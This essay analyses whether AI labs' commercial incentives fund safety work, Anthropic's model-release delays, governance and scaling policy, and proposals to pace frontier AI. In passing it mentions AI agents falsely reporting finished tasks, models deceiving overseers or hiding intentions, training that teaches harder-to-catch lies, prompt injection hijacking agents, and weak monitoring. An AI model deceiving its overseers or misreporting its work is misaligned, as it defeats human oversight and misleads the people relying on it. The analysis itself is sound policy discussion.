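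These are safety reasons, and Lindsey does not present them as commercial. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results that matter for a safe path to AGI (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Two teams at competing companies reached the same view, which suggests that the difficulty of the long-term project and the urgency of present problems were enough to cause the change. The comparison can't rule out commercial pressure, since Google sells models too.

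The long-term project of reverse-engineering models had attracted most of the research in this area. Shallow Review's 2025 review, *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, counted 33 papers on it, 11 on detecting lies and deception, and 9 on extracting knowledge that models do not reveal in their answers. The new priorities could therefore increase work on deception. If general systems are three or four years away, research that takes longer would come too late for the first of them, but it might be the only kind that works on systems far more capable than people.

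### Which safety problems do customers pay to have solved?

Drug companies put more research into medicines with larger markets, and AI labs have a similar reason to work hardest on the safety problems that cost them sales. Customers reward a fix when they can notice the problem and are harmed by it themselves. The ratings below are rough judgements based on those two conditions.

| Problem | Who notices a failure | Commercial reward for solving it |
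|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and broken code | The customer, often at once | Strong |
| Prompt injection, where hidden text in a web page or email takes control of an agent | The customer, after losing data or money | Strong, especially from businesses |
| Agents that falsely report finishing a task | A customer who checks | Growing as agents work for longer |
| Misuse, such as help with biological weapons | Victims, governments and the press | Indirect, through laws and reputation |
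| Deception by systems stronger than their overseers | Possibly nobody until the harm is done | Weak |

Interpretability has some commercial value. Amodei has pointed out that banks and operators of safety-critical equipment keep AI out of many uses because nobody can fully limit what it will do, and a few mistakes could do great damage. A lab that could look inside its models and give these buyers assurance would gain a new market. OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata, though that interest could be as much scientific as commercial.

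A bank wants assurance that a model won't make costly mistakes in its transactions, but it has much less reason to pay for proof that the model would behave well after becoming more capable than the people checking it. The work Christiano most wanted to see includes training AI to give correct answers where people can't easily judge them, and dealing with models that have information but don't reveal it. A customer who can't judge an answer also can't tell which lab's answer is more honest, so the more honest lab earns nothing extra.

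Commercial training can even make this problem harder to see. RLHF rewards answers that look good to raters, including some that are bad. Critics fear that it hides problems labs would otherwise have to solve. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or give a model a deliberately weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results, which produces realistic examples of deception to study. That is a good answer for labs that run such experiments, but customers don't pay for them, so they depend on what a lab's leaders choose to fund.

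Longer tasks may make more safety work commercially worthwhile. A programmer who leaves an agent working overnight loses money if it lies about the result and will prefer one that doesn't, so labs have a reason to reduce lies that customers could catch. Training only against those lies might also teach models to tell ones that are harder to catch, which would increase sales while making the underlying problem worse.

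The commercial route can leave more time for safety work on prompt injection and reliability, because customers pay for that work directly, which shortens the time it takes. Revenue also speeds the arrival of systems stronger than their overseers, but work on deception by those systems benefits only indirectly, from whatever share of chips company leaders give it and from tools developed for other purposes. Unless these indirect benefits are large, the commercial route probably leaves less time to solve deception, the problem that would be hardest to correct afterwards.

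## Can a lab that lives on sales hold a model back?

If customers won't pay for work on deception, a lab may have to delay a model they would pay for until that work is done. Anthropic held a model back over a different danger in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale because of its skill at hacking. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an essay from the Tech Trenches site, Anthropic said the model could find thousands of unpatched security holes in every major operating system. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but judged its practical advantage in finding them unclear.

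On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Ordinary customers had waited about nine weeks for a model of this class, while Anthropic's own staff had been using Mythos Preview since February. The restriction therefore gave defenders a head start on attackers, but it did not slow the research that leads to the next model.

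A commenter on the forum thread *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* objected that Anthropic did not trust the public with the model, yet gave it to companies that were among its biggest potential customers. This fairly describes who got access, though large companies also run much of the software that needed repair.

The cost of the restriction does not appear separately in Anthropic's accounts. All nine weeks of it fell in the second quarter, when revenue grew 144 percent, the fastest rate of the year. Anthropic was also short of chips that spring, so it might have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The Mythos case shows that a lab with paying customers can restrict a model for nine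 weeks while its other products sell well.

OpenAI had held back a model for longer when it had nothing to sell. In February 2019 it judged the language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full and published it in stages over the rest of the year. Amodei led the team that built GPT-2, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, argued publicly for withholding it.

### What would a quarter's delay cost?

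Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second to the third quarter of 2026. If a lab in its position released a new model one quarter late, it would lose about that much revenue, assuming sales stayed flat without the model and caught up as soon as it was released. Other assumptions give very different figures.

| What happens if the model is one quarter late | Revenue forgone ($bn) |
|---|---|
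| Half the rise comes anyway, from older models | 2.7 |
| Sales stay flat, then catch up at once | 5.4 |
| Sales fall by a fifth as customers switch to rivals, then catch up at once | 7.7 |
| All later growth also comes a quarter late, until sales level off at $30 billion a quarter | 18.4 |

In the last row, the lab earns in each quarter what it would otherwise have earned in the quarter before. The losses add up to the final level of quarterly sales minus the starting level, or $30 billion minus $11.6 billion.

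The first row probably fits Anthropic best. Its revenue grew by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by less in the third, which was Fable 5's first full quarter on sale, so much of the growth did not depend on that class of model. If a rival released a strong model during the delay, the cost would move towards the lower rows.

The lab would lose less profit than revenue, because it would also spend less on serving customers. If serving costs 30 cents per dollar of revenue, forgoing $5.4 billion in revenue means losing $3.8 billion in profit. If the lab would have had to rent the extra chips at twice the usual price, the lost profit falls to $2.2 billion. Anthropic has roughly $249 billion in cash, so it could absorb any figure in the table once.

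OpenAI has less room to hold a model back. Its revenue rose by about $3.3 billion in the third quarter. At its 2025 gross margin of 33 percent, its loss of $10.9 billion would have been about $1.1 billion larger without that increase. The larger danger is that flat sales would make investors less willing to cover its losses.

### Who could stop Anthropic from waiting?

Shareholders who dislike a delay have little power over Anthropic. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty would help the board defend a delay in court, but it does not require one, because the board decides how much weight to give each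 interest.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. People who bought shares in November cannot outvote either body. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), the founders lose this control once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

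The founders have more power than the trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting them overrule it if employees side with them, and he thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. If he's right, whether Anthropic holds a model back depends mainly on the seven founders, and the structure protects a decision to release as much as a decision to wait. Investors can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make new capital more expensive for a company with about $900 billion of commitments, most of them for compute.

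Mowshowitz also concludes from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone. It would accept outside evaluators even if other labs did not, but wanted any other limits on pace to apply to the whole industry. He thinks the company played down both the danger of its work and its willingness to pay for safety. The filing contains a conflict that no voting structure removes. Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, but its chief executive now wants to limit that process.

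### What happens when AI doubles the pace of research?

Anthropic changed one warning in its prospectus twice in two weeks. In the original filing of 26 October, the company cautioned that it might not notice a significant acceleration of its research until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI, as Rijo reported. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic announced it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was unsure.

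Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines the threshold in two ways. Models meet it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Otherwise, all of the following must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations without such help.
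- Automated research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a lab normally triples both its compute and its algorithmic efficiency each year, a ninefold gain in all. At double the rate, it would gain 81-fold. If compute still only tripled, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold, which is three times the normal rate on a logarithmic scale. Under the formula that weights labour and compute equally, this would take nine times as much labour if research compute stayed the same. More chips for research would lower that figure, and AI needs to account for only part of the doubling.

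METR had measured a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but says Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by then. Zinner reports that the private version of Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". Outsiders can't check the November decision because Anthropic has kept its forecasts for future models confidential.

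Anthropic does not have to stop anything when it crosses the threshold. It must carry out ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, and test its models' behaviour systematically. It must also publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It had already met another requirement, for finding jailbreaks, in October.

The policy sets much harder standards for the industry as a whole. At this threshold, a developer should have a strong argument that neither teams backed by leading states nor malicious insiders, including its chief executive, could steal its model or use it to cause a catastrophe. It should also be able to show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic recommends these standards but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

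### Do safety commitments loosen when a rival moves first?

All three of the leading labs with published safety policies have allowed for rivals that take fewer precautions.

| Policy | What the lab may do if rivals have weaker safeguards | What limits this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lower its required safeguards | It must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation |
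| Google, February 2025 | Make its own adoption of the framework depend on whether others adopt similar measures | None specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that severe harm does not become meaningfully more likely, and stay more protective than the rival |
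| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Go ahead without meeting the industry-wide standard | It must delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards and it does not |

OpenAI's rule starts strict and loosens after a rival acts, whereas Anthropic's now applies a strict standard only in certain circumstances. If Anthropic has developed or will soon develop a model that crosses the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Amodei himself says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this requirement will seldom apply.

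Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The argument is sound if the developer that stops can't persuade anyone to follow. It also suits a company that earns more by continuing, and every frontier lab can make the same argument at the same time.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the change the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government, after which there are "no commitments, only statements of intent". He preferred this to pretending that the old system worked. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company to a mast. That description is too strong because the 2024 version contained an exception, although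 it applied only if a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The company still says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the policy doesn't cover.

### Would a lab know when to wait?

A lab has to find a danger before it can decide to hold a model back, and competition has shortened safety testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. One of them recalled that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule to more efficient methods, including automated tests. Automation can speed up checks for known problems, but it helps less with problems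 that nobody has thought to test for.

A lab can also release a model despite its testers' doubts. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off about the GPT-4o update that flattered its users, but the company released it because its standard tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. A month earlier, Google had cut corners on disclosure by releasing its flagship Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks before publishing the safety report.

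These cases date from 2024 and 2025, and the press accounts rely on people inside or close to the company. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a more recent check. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing goals of their own was low. METR's best guess in October was the same, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it put less weight on safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

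That makes the Mythos case less reassuring. Hacking skill is fairly easy to measure because a model either breaks into a test system or doesn't, so Anthropic could see the danger and act on it. If a model hid its intentions, its makers would have no such evidence, and a lab would have to give up sales over a risk it could not demonstrate.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. It wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how well they follow human intentions and values. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

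Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders, from the teams that build its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This may set the company back more than the delay, because chips freed from pretraining can still run experiments or serve customers, but researchers moved to security stop working on the next model.

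The share price rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). With about 18 billion shares, the company gained roughly $260 billion in value, fourteen times the largest loss in the table above. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or taken it as a sign that the next model would be powerful. Nolan also describes rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which Anthropic had not confirmed. One day's trading isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but investors clearly did not punish the company for the announcement.

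### Making it cheaper to wait

A lab that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so several proposals would make all the labs wait. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter of 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter leaves open when anyone should use those tools to slow down. Tech Trenches describes a similar report that Clark co-wrote, in which Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same.

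Amodei's November outline for legislation is more specific. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block models that pass certain capability levels without better safeguards. It would also make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

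This wait is the reverse of the Mythos restriction, since a lab could sell the new model but not use it to speed up its capabilities research, so it would lose little revenue. Suppose the new model makes research 20 percent faster. In 90 days with the old model, a lab does 90 days' work where it could have done 108, so it falls 18 days behind. At that rate, Anthropic's 14-day trial sets it back less than three days. If each new model doubled the pace, a 90-day wait would set a lab back 90 days, which could use up most of a lead of a few months. The rule would therefore delay labs little now and most when AI was improving itself fastest, which is the situation it is meant for. It would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would need to know which model a lab's researchers were using and for what.

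On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied for Anthropic that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. His figures show that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, so a limit that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed the much more capable o3.

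David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. It is strongest against audits and resident evaluators, whose cost does not shrink with the size of the lab. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.07 percent of Anthropic's current sales but 5 percent of those of a lab with $1 billion in sales. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary burdens, though the effect would depend on which developers a law counted as small.

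The charge is weaker against the waiting period, which applies to whichever lab advances the frontier and lets the others catch up. But letting others catch up also makes the waiting period less effective as a safety measure. An American law would not make Chinese labs wait, and Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first.
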